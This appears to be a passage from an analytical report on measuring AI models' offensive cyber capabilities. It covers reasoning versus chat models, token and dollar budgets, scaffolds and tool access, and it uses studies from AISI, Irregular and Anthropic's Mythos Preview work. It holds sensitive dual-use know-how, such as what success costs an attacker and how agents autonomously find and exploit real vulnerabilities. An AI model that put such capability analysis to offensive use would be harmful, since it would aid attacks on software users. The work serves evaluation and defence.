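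Other explanations would also fit the results. Some malware questions may depend mostly on noticing the right line in a long log, which extra reasoning might not help with. Flawed questions could also lower every model's score. Llama models generated most of the questions, and although experts checked and edited every one, scoring is all-or-nothing, so a single debatable option can make a model lose all credit for a question.

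A less likely explanation is that the long logs left the models too little room for reasoning. When the team shortened the logs, most models did slightly worse, if anything.

The most direct test of the conjecture would be to train a model on security reasoning and run it on the same questions. Levi and colleagues did something close to this when they tried their security models, called CyberPal 2.0, on the threat-intelligence part. They compared each one with the general-purpose Qwen3 model of the same size:

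| Model size (parameters) | Exact answers, Qwen3 | Exact answers, CyberPal 2.0 | Partial credit, Qwen3 | Partial credit, CyberPal 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 5.95% | 19.39% | 10.12% | 51.85% |
| 8 billion | 42.86% | 38.61% | 58.59% | 65.60% |
| 14 billion | 43.54% | 45.07% | 63.12% | 67.78% |

Security training raised the partial-credit score at every size, but results for exact answers were mixed. The smallest model's big improvement is hard to interpret because its starting score was low. A model that reads the question and picks options reasonably well should do better than 10% on partial credit, so many of its answers may have been in the wrong format. GPT-4o, a general-purpose chat model, got 53.57% exactly right with the same prompts, well ahead of all three security models.

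These results give the conjecture little support, but they don't refute it. The CyberPal models are small. They were trained on texts of at most 8,192 tokens, so Levi and colleagues skipped the malware part, whose logs run to about 32,000 tokens even when shortened. Deason and colleagues list GPT-5 and Claude 4 among the models released after they finished their research, so their scores don't show how newer reasoning models would do.

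### Single answers and long runs

Reasoning could matter more when an agent has to take many steps than when a model answers one question. Suppose a network attack takes 30 steps and fails if any step is wrong. If reasoning raises the chance of getting each step right from 95% to 97%, the chance of completing the attack rises from 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, to 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. The gain would be smaller if the agent could recover from its mistakes, and it could disappear if the extra reasoning used up tokens that the agent needed later.

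Zhang and colleagues found some support for this idea by prompting nine chat models to think step by step before each action. On the two simulated networks, the prompt lowered one model's average score and raised those of seven, including GPT-4o's, which rose from 56.3 to 73.3. On the other tests, where the models mainly answered questions about a text or a piece of code, the prompt raised the scores of four models and lowered those of five, none by more than 2.4 points.

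The evidence is thin because the tool-use results come from only two networks and a handful of runs. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 61.1 to 44.5 with the prompt, nearly as large a change as GPT-4o's but in the opposite direction. The team cut the extra question-and-answer tests to 100 samples, yet the scores without the prompt match those from the full tests. The scores with and without the prompt may therefore not cover the same questions.

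Prompting GPT-4o to reason and switching on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode also had opposite effects on the networks. One likely reason is that GPT-4o had plenty of room to improve, whereas Claude already had perfect scores. The methods also differ, since Claude's developers had trained it to reason and GPT-4o was only prompted to.

Neither result shows how reasoning affects performance over hours of work with real tools. The simulator is a simple text game, whereas attempting a hard capture-the-flag task can involve writing programs, reading long outputs and abandoning several approaches. To measure that, evaluators would need to run the same model on such tasks with reasoning on and off, and give both versions enough tokens to finish.

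### Test settings that favour one side

Many evaluators ask every model to explain its answer, which makes chat models reason too. *Advancing Software Vulnerability Detection with Reasoning LLMs* prompted all five models to give their analysis step by step. Levi and colleagues required an explanation before the final answer because they had found this improved results on complex security questions. Such tests compare trained reasoning with prompted reasoning, and probably show a smaller gap than they would if the chat models did not reason at all.

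Prompts that ask for only an answer should favour models in thinking mode, which can still reason before responding. The standard agent in *DefenderBench* used such prompts, with a fixed answer format and no space for an explanation. This makes it more noteworthy that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking version did not score higher overall.

Length limits can hurt reasoning models in particular. *Cybench*'s original output limit, which often left o1-preview with an empty response, is an extreme case. Levi and colleagues ran gpt-oss, a family of open reasoning models from OpenAI, at medium reasoning effort because the full reasoning could otherwise exceed the model's maximum window and cause failures. The 20-billion-parameter version of their CyberPal 2.0 beat gpt-oss-20B at that setting by an average of 9.5 points over nine benchmarks, but high effort with a larger window might have narrowed the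 lead.

Evaluators also set a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. Yang and colleagues used 0.3 for chat models and 0.6 for their own reasoning model, to allow it more varied reasoning. Levi and colleagues used zero, which removes nearly all randomness, for consistency. Using one temperature for every model makes the conditions equal but may favor one kind of model, while using separate temperatures adds another difference between the models being compared.

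The way answers are extracted from responses can affect scores more than any of these settings. Yang and colleagues took each answer from the last line of the response. DeepHat, a security model that often ignored the instruction to put its answer there, scored 0.4% at identifying attack techniques, but that score does not reliably measure how many it recognised. The same problem occurs when a reasoning model reaches its output limit before it finishes reasoning, because it never writes the answer line.

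## Experiments that vary the computing budget

Evaluators can measure how many successes a cap on the computing budget prevents by allowing much larger budgets and recording when the additional successes occur. Most of the recent experiments compare reasoning models with one another, so they show how strongly a security score depends on the budget, but not whether chat models would gain as much from a larger budget.

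### Fifty million tokens or a thousand turns

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular tested much larger budgets in a joint study. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, explains why the usual budget caps had come into question. Caps keep tests affordable, but they rest on the assumption that a bigger budget would barely change the score. That used to be roughly true, because agents lost track of their work, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long runs. A bigger budget mostly made their failed attempts longer.

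AISI and Irregular each tested leading models released before and during November 2025 on part of their private task collections. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one pass through the agent's loop. Both used context compaction or a similar method.

Private tasks reduce the risk that a model saw the solutions during training. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes one part of its collection as self-contained exercises that test skills such as cryptographic analysis and that experts design to avoid overlap with public challenges. But outsiders can't inspect private tasks or repeat the tests.

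Both older and newer models succeeded more often with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, no attempt succeeded within 10 million tokens but at least one did within 50 million. AISI concludes that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the budgets that evaluators typically allow. The 8% applies only to the tasks chosen for the study, and the share could differ across the whole collection.

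Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens per attempt, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates this with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. Another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

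Individual runs were fairly cheap. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and none cost as much as $60. Irregular's runs averaged less than $1 on easier tasks and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, with a few hard tasks approaching $100. Repetition makes such tests expensive. At $10 a run, ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $7,100 for a single model.

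AISI and Irregular ran enough attempts to show that larger budgets help, but too few to estimate success rates precisely. They also couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Older and newer models ran in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the models themselves differ in how well they use a larger budget. But AISI and Irregular grouped models by release date, not by whether they reason, so the study does not show that reasoning training caused the difference.

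*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) found the same logarithmic pattern on simulated networks, with no plateau among seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

### Ten reasoning models on 71 tasks

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues published success curves for ten models on AISI's set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Each model attempted every task five times, using a simple agent loop with context compaction and a limit of 50 million tokens. The agent received feedback on whether it had succeeded, but not on partial progress.

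McFadyen and colleagues reused these results from earlier AISI tests. Their own experiment ran six models on five benchmarks outside security, with the same prompts and settings for every model. The security tests followed a very similar procedure but were not part of that controlled experiment. The oldest of the ten models was o3, released in April 2025, so none was a chat model.

All ten curves were still rising at the cap of 50 million tokens, but the threshold for "still rising" was low. McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain between 25 million and 50 million tokens, and counted a curve as nearly flat if it was climbing by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling. Each model made 355 attempts, so a single success added 0.28 points, and two successes in that range were enough for a curve to count as rising. The result shows that the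 cap was too low to catch every success, but not that a much larger budget would bring large gains. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later account of the same research, does report that the latest models scored higher still with more than 100 million tokens.

Newer models almost always did better at the budget cap. The rank correlation between release date and final score was 0.944, where 1 would mean that every newer model beat every older one. Release date correlated just as strongly with how steeply a model's score rose with budget, so the gap between generations tended to widen as the budget grew.

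A small token cap can make progress look slower than it is. For each leading model, AISI estimated the length of the tasks it could complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend in this length was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens per task than with a cap of 2.5 million.

Extra tokens help more on some kinds of task than others. In the experiment outside security, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from about 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the models gained almost nothing beyond 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that larger budgets help most when an agent can check its own work, for example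 by testing an exploit. If so, a large budget should help more on a capture-the-flag task than on a multiple-choice quiz about attackers, although neither study included such a quiz.

A fixed token budget can also be split into several short attempts instead of one long one. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on the non-security benchmarks. On TerminalBench, one attempt with 10 million tokens solved 65.7% of the tasks on average, while ten attempts with 1 million tokens each solved 72.0% at least once. Newer models benefited less from splitting the budget. The comparison did not include the reused security data, so it remains unclear which approach works better for hacking tasks.

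### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model's higher score could mean that it solves tasks older models couldn't, solves the same tasks more often, or finishes them before the tokens run out. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately with three regressions. They scaled release dates from 0 to 1, so each coefficient estimates the change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty.

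| Measure | Definition | Coefficient on the security tasks | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Whether a model solves a task in at least two of its five attempts | +0.488 | About 49 points more likely to solve the task at least twice |
| Reliability | Share of attempts that succeed, on tasks within the model's reach | +0.218 | About 22 points higher |
| Efficiency | Logarithm (base 10) of the output tokens needed for a success, on tasks within reach | −0.599 | About a quarter as many tokens |

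The efficiency coefficient is on a logarithmic scale, so its size can't be compared directly with the other two. A value of −0.599 means the newest model needed about 25% (10^−0.599) of the output tokens that the oldest one did. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress across all their benchmarks came mainly from reach and reliability. That is less clear for security, which had the largest efficiency gain of the six benchmarks they analysed.

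Newer models can reach harder tasks, so the efficiency estimate does not compare all models on the same tasks. When McFadyen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 27 tasks within reach of all ten models, the coefficient shrank to −0.396, which still means about 60% fewer tokens. These were easy tasks, and the saving on harder ones may be larger. The figures cover only output tokens, but the 50-million-token limit also includes input tokens, so a model that writes a quarter as much does not necessarily use a quarter of the budget.

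Efficiency matters most under a tight token cap, where a model that uses fewer tokens can finish tasks that another has to abandon. Under a generous cap, both may finish, and differences in reach matter more. Reach and reliability improved mostly on the harder tasks, partly because the easiest ones left little room for improvement.

Although newer models did better on average, AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

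### Turns, tokens, dollars or hours

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted EnIGMA, a scaffold for capture-the-flag tasks. EnIGMA stopped an agent once it had spent $3 on a task. *Cyber-Zero* replaced that limit with 40 turns to keep conditions consistent, because models have different prices.

They object to a dollar cap because it gives cheaper models more tokens. For example, if one model costs $1 per million tokens and another costs $10, a $3 cap allows the first model 3 million tokens and the second 300,000. A price cut could also raise a model's score without any change to the model.

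A turn cap avoids that problem but does not count reasoning tokens. Over 40 turns, a chat model that writes 200 tokens before each command writes 8,000 in total, while a reasoning model that writes 5,000 before each command writes 200,000. Turn caps also penalise models that work in many small steps. Zhuo and colleagues trained their own models on simulated runs of at most 40 turns, so the same limit at test time may have suited those models better than some of their rivals.

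This effect could be large. On *Cybench*, *Beyond Success Rate* recorded an average of about 145 tool calls per attempt for DeepSeek v4 Flash and 21 for GPT-5.5. The average costs were much closer, at about $0.42 and $0.36. A limit of 40 calls would probably have stopped many of DeepSeek's attempts and few of GPT-5.5's, whereas a dollar limit affected the two models much more similarly.

Each unit suits a different question:

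| Unit | Which models it tends to favour | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Those that do a lot in each turn, including reasoning models that think at length | How much can a model achieve with a limited number of actions? |
| Tokens | Those that write little before each action, often chat models | How well does a model use a given amount of text? |
| Dollars | Cheap models, and those whose providers discount repeated text | What can someone with a fixed amount of money do? |
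| Hours | Fast models running on fast hardware | What can an agent do before a deadline? |

None of these units measures computing power directly. A token from a large model usually takes more computation than one from a small model, and developers divide text into tokens in different ways. Prices depend on business decisions as well as costs, and the time a run takes can depend on how busy the provider is. An evaluator can reduce the problem by recording all four units during each run and plotting success against each. The unit used for the cap still matters, because the evaluator can't tell from these records what would have happened if a stopped run had continued.

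### Cost per success

A success rate does not show how much a success costs. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure that does, called the expected cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

Suppose a chat model makes 100 attempts at $0.50 each and succeeds twice, which costs $25 per success. A reasoning model makes ten attempts at $10 each and succeeds five times, which costs $20 per success. The reasoning model's success rate is 25 times higher (50% versus 2%), but someone who can keep trying would pay only a fifth less per success by using it.

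With so few successes, even that difference is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the chat model's success rate is about 0.2% to 7%, so its true cost per success could plausibly be from about $7 to $200. Cost per success is most useful when success rates are low, but that is also when evaluators need the most attempts to estimate it.

Irregular gives two examples from a leading model. On a task about a misused cryptographic scheme, the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81 on average, so a success cost $224 on average. The model succeeded in 4.16% of runs on another task, which required moving from one machine to another and exploiting a known flaw. Each of those runs cost $40.18 on average, so a success cost $965. The task with the higher success rate was more than four times as expensive to solve. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a task as practically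 solved when a success costs a manageable amount, even if the model usually fails.

The cap on turns strongly affects these figures. On the network task, where Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, successful runs cost $7.15 on average. Most of the money went on failed runs that continued for much longer. If every successful run had cost $10 or less, stopping all runs at $10 would have reduced the cost per success to about $240.

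AISI and Irregular found a similar trade-off in their joint study. On difficult tasks, cost per success fell at first as they raised the budget, because very short runs rarely succeeded. It then rose as more of the money went to agents that had already made a fatal mistake or taken a hopeless approach. Evaluators can use the lowest point on this curve to estimate what an efficient attacker would pay. Capping runs at that budget could understate what a model can do, however, since some of the hardest tasks may take longer to solve.

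Cost per success is most relevant to attackers who can try many targets and lose little when they fail. It is much less relevant to a spy agency that might get only one attempt before its target notices. Irregular also warns that prices change, and suggests reporting token counts alongside dollars. When a model never succeeds, cost per success is undefined, so the evaluator should state how much they spent, since failure after spending $10,000 is stronger evidence that the model can't do the task than failure after spending $2.

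### Attack and defence under a dollar cap

*Beyond Success Rate*, from July 2026, used dollar budgets to compare attack with defence. It ran the same kind of agent on 39 *Cybench* tasks and on 31 questions from BOTS v1, the Splunk log investigation. The BOTS questions concern a defaced website and a ransomware infection. The agent could also look up outside information, and it earned fewer points if it needed hints after a wrong answer. Each model made three attempts at every task, usually capped at $2.10 each.

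The researchers estimated the effect of a smaller budget by counting any attempt in the finished runs that cost more than $0.80 as a failure. The agents did not know their budgets, so this is a reasonable substitute for rerunning the tests.

| Model | *Cybench*, $0.80 cap | *Cybench*, full run | BOTS points, $0.80 cap | BOTS points, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
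| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

*Beyond Success Rate* concludes that attack tasks benefit from extra computing, while defensive investigation depends more on disciplined use of tools. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash fit this conclusion, but GPT-5.5 gained more on defence (6.9 points) than on attack (2.6 points).

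Much of the pattern could come from how close each model already was to a perfect score. Claude had little room to improve on BOTS, and GPT-5.5 had little on *Cybench*. DeepSeek v4 Flash provides the best evidence that the two kinds of task really differ, because it had room to improve on both benchmarks but improved only on *Cybench*.

The researchers also ran DeepSeek v4 Flash on BOTS again with a higher cap of $4.20, and its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The agent didn't spend more under the higher cap. Its total cost was $39.29, compared with $43.50 under the lower one. A separate limit of 250 messages stopped 14 of the 93 attempts in the run with the higher cap and 8 in the other run. The experiment shows that the dollar cap wasn't limiting the agent, but it doesn't show what the agent could have done with a longer run.

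The evidence for disciplined tool use comes mainly from comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4.8 earned the most BOTS points with 603 tool calls over 93 attempts, or about 6.5 per attempt. DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 calls, about 48 per attempt, and scored 21 points lower. GPT-5.5 made 1,481 calls and cost almost twice as much as Claude, but scored 13 points lower. However, heavy tool use could be a result of failure rather than its cause, because an agent that hasn't found the answer may keep searching.

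More reasoning made little difference on BOTS for GPT-5.5, the only model the study tested at two effort settings. The model scored 81.0% at its standard setting and 81.4% at high reasoning effort, while the cost rose by about 14%. This comparison doesn't show how a reasoning model would differ from a chat model. The result fits the idea that finding the right log entry matters more in these investigations than thinking about it for longer.

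Some models may also have known the answers already, because BOTS v1 is public and dates from 2017. When the researchers gave the models only the questions, with no logs or tools, Claude Opus 4.8 still earned 50.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%. A larger search budget can't improve scores on questions a model already answers correctly from memory, so a test on new incidents might show a larger benefit from extra computing.

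The study lists a cost per solve on *Cybench* of $1.16 for GPT-5.5 and $1.45 for DeepSeek v4 Flash. It appears to have divided the cost of all three attempts at each task by the number of tasks solved in an average round. If Claude Opus 4.8's total of $94.58 covered only one round, its attempts would have averaged $2.43 each, which is above the cap. Irregular's definition requires dividing by the number of successful attempts, which gives about $0.39 for GPT-5.5 and $0.48 for DeepSeek v4 Flash and leaves the order of the models unchanged.

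GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest listed cost per solve, at $0.42, even though it solved only 9.4% of the tasks. Its safeguards led it to refuse 106 of 117 attempts, and a refusal costs almost nothing. Cost per solve can therefore make a model look cheap even if it refuses most tasks, so evaluators should also report the success rate and the number of refusals.

### The case for low budgets

Tests with low budgets show what people with little money can do with a model. On *Cybench*, GPT-5.5 solved 91.5% of the tasks for no more than $0.80 per attempt. Its score of 94.0% for the full run doesn't show how cheap most of those successes were. Differences between models can also be larger at low budgets. At $0.80, DeepSeek v4 Flash was about 20 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, but its lead fell to 12 points in the full runs.

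Many attackers could afford an occasional attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, at AISI's average cost of $10. The difference in price matters more to someone who wants to attack a thousand systems, because one attempt at each would cost about $10,000 at that average and at most $800 with a cap of $0.80 per attempt. When evaluators set a low budget, they should consider how many attempts the user is likely to make as well as how much money the user has.

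Defenders often need cheap results too. A security team that receives a thousand alerts a day is unlikely to spend $10 investigating each one, so a model that does well only on long runs may be of little use for routine checks. The team could reserve an expensive model for alerts that seem serious and use a cheaper one for the rest. If a chat model outperforms a reasoning model at the lower price, it is the right choice for the routine work, even if it would do worse than the reasoning model at 50 million tokens.

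Keeping an old, low cap also makes new scores easier to compare with earlier ones. AISI used a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it estimated how quickly cyber capabilities were growing, but acknowledged that this cap understates what leading models can do. Running a model once with a high cap can provide scores at both the low and high caps if the agent does not know its budget.

The same budget also buys more tokens as prices fall. If the price per token drops by 90%, a run that costs $10 today will cost $1, and people who can now afford only the low end of the curve will be able to afford runs much further along it.

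## Comparisons that change the scaffold, the tools or the starting information

An agent with plenty of tokens can still fail because its scaffold hides the output it needs or because it cannot run code. The cleanest way to measure such effects is to keep the model fixed and change one part of the set-up. Recent experiments of this kind show how much the set-up can matter, but few included a chat model, so they rarely show whether the effect differs between reasoning models and chat models.

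### One model in five scaffolds

In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (May 2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues ran a single model, alias2-mini, in five scaffolds on 33 of the *Cybench* tasks. They stopped each run at the estimated time provided with the task.

| Scaffold | Tasks solved, of 33 | Input tokens | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | 1.01 billion | $5,122 |
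| Codex | 15 | 339 million | $1,713 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | 193 million | $970 |
| GCAI | 10 | 294 million | $1,279 |
| CAI | 7 | 159 million | $727 |

Claude Code, Codex and Mistral Vibe are coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. CAI and GCAI come from Alias Robotics, the Spanish company behind alias2-mini, where seven of the paper's eight authors work. The company's two scaffolds did no better than any of the others, so there is little reason to suspect bias in the individual scores. The paper's recommendation to combine scaffolds calls for more caution, because the authors are developing CSI, a system that combines them.

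The gap between the best and worst scaffolds is probably real. Claude Code solved nine tasks that CAI did not, and CAI solved one that Claude Code did not. Ten fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 2% of the time. Claude Code and Codex also solved everything GCAI solved, plus five more tasks. This is weaker evidence, since five fair coin flips all land the same way about 6% of the time.

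The time limits were equal, but other conditions differed. CAI caps each run at $10 and 100 turns, and it gives the model a small set of tools instead of an unrestricted command line. The model issued 386 commands in CAI over the whole test, compared with 3,437 in Codex. Its low score in CAI could come from the tools or the caps. The cost figures don't settle which, because the listed total is more than twice the $330 that 33 runs could cost under the $10 cap.

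The scaffold also affected how much the model wrote. On one reverse-engineering task that no scaffold solved, the first request to the model contained 1,600 tokens in Claude Code and 37,800 in GCAI, which puts all its instructions and methods at the start. Over the following hour, Claude Code used 18.2 million input tokens and compacted its context three times, while Codex used 5.3 million without compacting. The model wrote about 1,390 tokens per response in Claude Code and 284 in Mistral Vibe. Changing the scaffold therefore had partly the same effect as changing the reasoning effort, although that setting stayed the same.

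Together, Claude Code, Codex, GCAI and CAI solved 17 tasks, two more than the best of them alone, and Mistral Vibe solved one that the other four had missed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues take this as evidence that different scaffolds complement each other. But running four scaffolds once each also gives the model four attempts at each task. In an earlier Alias Robotics test that allowed three attempts under somewhat different limits, the same model solved 16. The natural comparison would have been four runs in Claude Code alone. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs might recover some of the tasks that only one scaffold solved.

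They also ran the four scaffolds in parallel on each task and let the agents share notes in a common file. The agents solved 19 tasks, compared with 17 in a parallel run without sharing. The paper lists five tasks gained and one lost, which would make 21, not 19. Three of the five gains came from CAI, which never read or wrote any notes, so sharing can't explain them. Chance could explain them, since each configuration ran only once.

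Some tables in the paper give much higher totals for the same scaffolds: 20 for Codex, 19 for CAI, 18 for Claude Code and 17 for GCAI, with 29 tasks solved by at least one scaffold. The main results come from runs made after a fix to the anti-cheating measures, so the higher totals may come from earlier runs. If they do, a change to the test environment moved CAI from second place to last.

### Seven models and a choice of scaffolds

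*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) varied the model as well as the scaffold. The agent receives the source code of a real program and must write an input that makes the program take a particular path at a particular line. Finding a vulnerability requires much the same skill, but the tasks don't include exploitation. The benchmark has 60 tasks from 16 programs, and the agent gets a single attempt at each, with 24 hours to complete it. In the main version, the agent can query a checker that reports how close its latest input came.

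Five of the seven models ran in both Claude Code and Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold, and two of those also ran in a scaffold from their own developer:

| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% | |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% | |

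The five models averaged 33.0% in Claude Code and 7.2% in Terminus 2, and each scored 14 to 32 points lower in Terminus 2. Chance can't plausibly explain drops that large in every model. If an evaluator had tested a reasoning model in Claude Code and a chat model in Terminus 2, the scaffolds alone could have produced a 30-point gap.

The ranking changed too, but the evidence for that is weaker. GLM-5.2 was 6.7 points ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code and 10.7 points behind it in Terminus 2. With one attempt at each of 60 tasks, those differences have standard errors of about 9 and 7 points, so the reversal could be noise. Noise is a less likely explanation for the change in Kimi-K2.6, which tied with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code but was 17 points behind it in Terminus 2. One trial per task is enough to detect a scaffold that ruins most runs, but it can't reliably rank models whose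 scores differ by only a few tasks.

Missing data add to the uncertainty, because Shi and colleagues left out attempts that produced no score. They report one success for Kimi-K2.6 in Terminus 2 and a success rate of 3.7%, which is one in 27. If both figures are right, they left out 33 of the 60 attempts. Counting those as failures would lower the rate to 1.7%.

Shi and colleagues report that both models did better in their developers' scaffolds than in Terminus 2, but they caution against generalising from two cases. In the table, both models did about twice as well in Claude Code as in their developers' scaffolds, so a model doesn't necessarily perform best in the scaffold its developer wrote. The study classes Claude Code as generic, but it is Anthropic's product, and none of the seven models comes from Anthropic.

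Kimi-K2.6 solved far more tasks in Kimi Code than in Terminus 2, even though it made fewer tool calls there, with a median of about 68 per run compared with 242 in Terminus 2.

The study varied reasoning effort for one model, GLM-5.1 in Claude Code. With the checker available, it solved 25.0% of the tasks at low effort, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. The rise from low to high is eight tasks, with a standard error of about 8 points, so it could be due to chance. Without the checker, the scores were 6.7%, 3.3% and 18.3%. In both versions of the test, the model had scored lower at its default setting than at any of these three, which also suggests a good deal of noise. Switching the same model from Claude Code to Terminus 2 lowered its score by 21.6 points, more than the whole range of scores across the effort settings. Every model ran at its default effort in the main comparison, and the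 study presents none of them as a chat model.

### Scaffolds written for chat models

Evaluators ran the first reasoning models in scaffolds developed with chat models. In 2024, *Cybench* compared its standard scaffold with three others, including one in which the model gave only a command. Zhang and colleagues tested all four only on two chat models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran o1-preview in the standard scaffold, where it solved 10% of the tasks, compared with 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

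That result is weak evidence of which model was better at hacking. The standard scaffold made chat models plan in writing, which o1-preview already did by itself. Nobody in that study tried a command-only scaffold, which might have suited o1-preview better or might have made no difference.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran into the problem the same year on general agent tasks. In METR's usual scaffold, o1-preview did not beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was good at making plans but poor at using tools and responding to feedback. It did better after METR adapted the scaffold to it, but METR had too little time to find out how much more it would improve with further adaptation.

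Developers now train reasoning models to use tools, and products such as Claude Code and Codex leave most of the planning to the model. Chat models may therefore now be at a disadvantage instead of reasoning models, because they no longer get the prompts that once made them plan. This is a guess, since no one has repeated the 2024 comparison with both kinds of model in both kinds of scaffold.

A new model can be a poor fit for an old scaffold. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, keeps a fixed set of agents and tries each new model in them. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) leaves Claude Opus 4.7 out of a chart of success against the number of actions because the model interacts with XBOW's system in a way that makes that count less meaningful.

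### What tools and information change

A shell, or command line, lets an agent test an idea instead of predicting the result. The checker in *SWE-Test* provides a similar benefit, which can be measured cleanly because the same tasks exist with and without it. With the checker, the average score of the seven models in Claude Code rose from 19.3% to 36.4%.

The gain from the checker varied widely between models. Qwen3.8-Max rose only from 50.0% to 55.0%, while Kimi-K2.6 rose from 8.3% to 35.0%. Its successor, Kimi-K3, rose from 25.0% to 35.0%, so its lead of nearly 17 points over Kimi-K2.6 disappeared when both had the checker. Models that could already work out the right input from the code had less use for feedback. If reasoning training strengthens that ability, reasoning models should lead chat models by the most when neither can run anything, and by less when both can check their guesses.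 That prediction still needs to be tested with chat models.

Specialist software can take over part of the work. Address Sanitizer, for example, detects when a program misuses its memory, so an agent that makes the program crash knows that it has found a real error. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that all 112 bugs Claude Opus 4.6 reported in the Firefox browser with this kind of confirmation were genuine. Without such a tool, the score would also depend on the model's judgement about its own findings. XBOW likewise gives its agents ready-made attack tools, so they need to choose the right tool but don't have to write it first, as an agent with only a plain shell may have to.

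The information that the agent starts with can matter as much as its tools. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the details for about fifteen security benchmarks. Five of them test related skills on real flaws from quite different starting points:

| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | A description of the vulnerability | Make the program crash |
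| ExploitBench | A description, with standard protections switched on | Gain as much control as it can, up to running its own code |
| ExploitGym | A description, with standard protections switched off | Run its own code |
| SCONE-bench | The code of a financial contract on the Ethereum blockchain | Find the flaw and exploit it |
| CVE-Bench, as OpenAI runs it | A web application, with no description and no source code | Find the flaw and exploit it |

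A high score on CyberGym shows that a model can use a description of a flaw, but not that it could have found the flaw without one. If one report gives a chat model's CyberGym result and another gives a reasoning model's CVE-Bench result, the difference in starting information probably affects the scores more than any difference between the models.

Internet access can help an agent by giving it manuals and reports of known flaws. It can also change what a test measures, because people publish solutions to old competition tasks such as those in *Cybench*, and an agent with a browser may be able to look up the answer. OpenAI reports scores with browsing on some security benchmarks, and Epoch AI used only those scores. *SWE-Test* also allowed network access, while Anthropic ran its search for new vulnerabilities offline.

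AISI tightened internet access in its tests after incidents in 2026. Models tested under the new rules have fewer sources of help than those tested before, so a plot of scores over time may understate progress from that point on. The effect will vary between tasks, because some need no outside information and others depend on the details of particular software. An evaluator can measure it by rerunning one or two older models under the new rules. Without these reruns, an evaluator can't tell whether a small drop in scores between generations reflects a loss of skill or the new rules.

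### Small models and Claude Mythos Preview

An argument over starting information began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company gave the model only to selected partners because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic describe a simple scaffold. They put a whole software project in a container with no internet access, started Claude Code and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the project's files by how likely they were to contain a flaw. Each run then started from a different file, but the agent could read the rest of the code, run the program and use a debugger. A final agent checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

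About a thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. They found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, along with several dozen other problems. On FreeBSD, a related system, the agent went through hundreds of files over several hours, found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote a working exploit for it, all without human help after the first request.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argued that much of this ability was already widely available. He is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a company that finds and repairs vulnerabilities with AI. He gave eight cheaper models the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw and explained what the function did and which data came from the network. All eight identified the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The older OpenBSD flaw was much harder for them. One model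 identified the whole problem, several identified part of it, and one classified the code as robust.

Fort acknowledges that the small models were given the relevant code, while Mythos Preview had to find it. He also notes that the prompts often contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when numbers wrap around. He calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous search. The small models also had no tools and had to answer in a single call.

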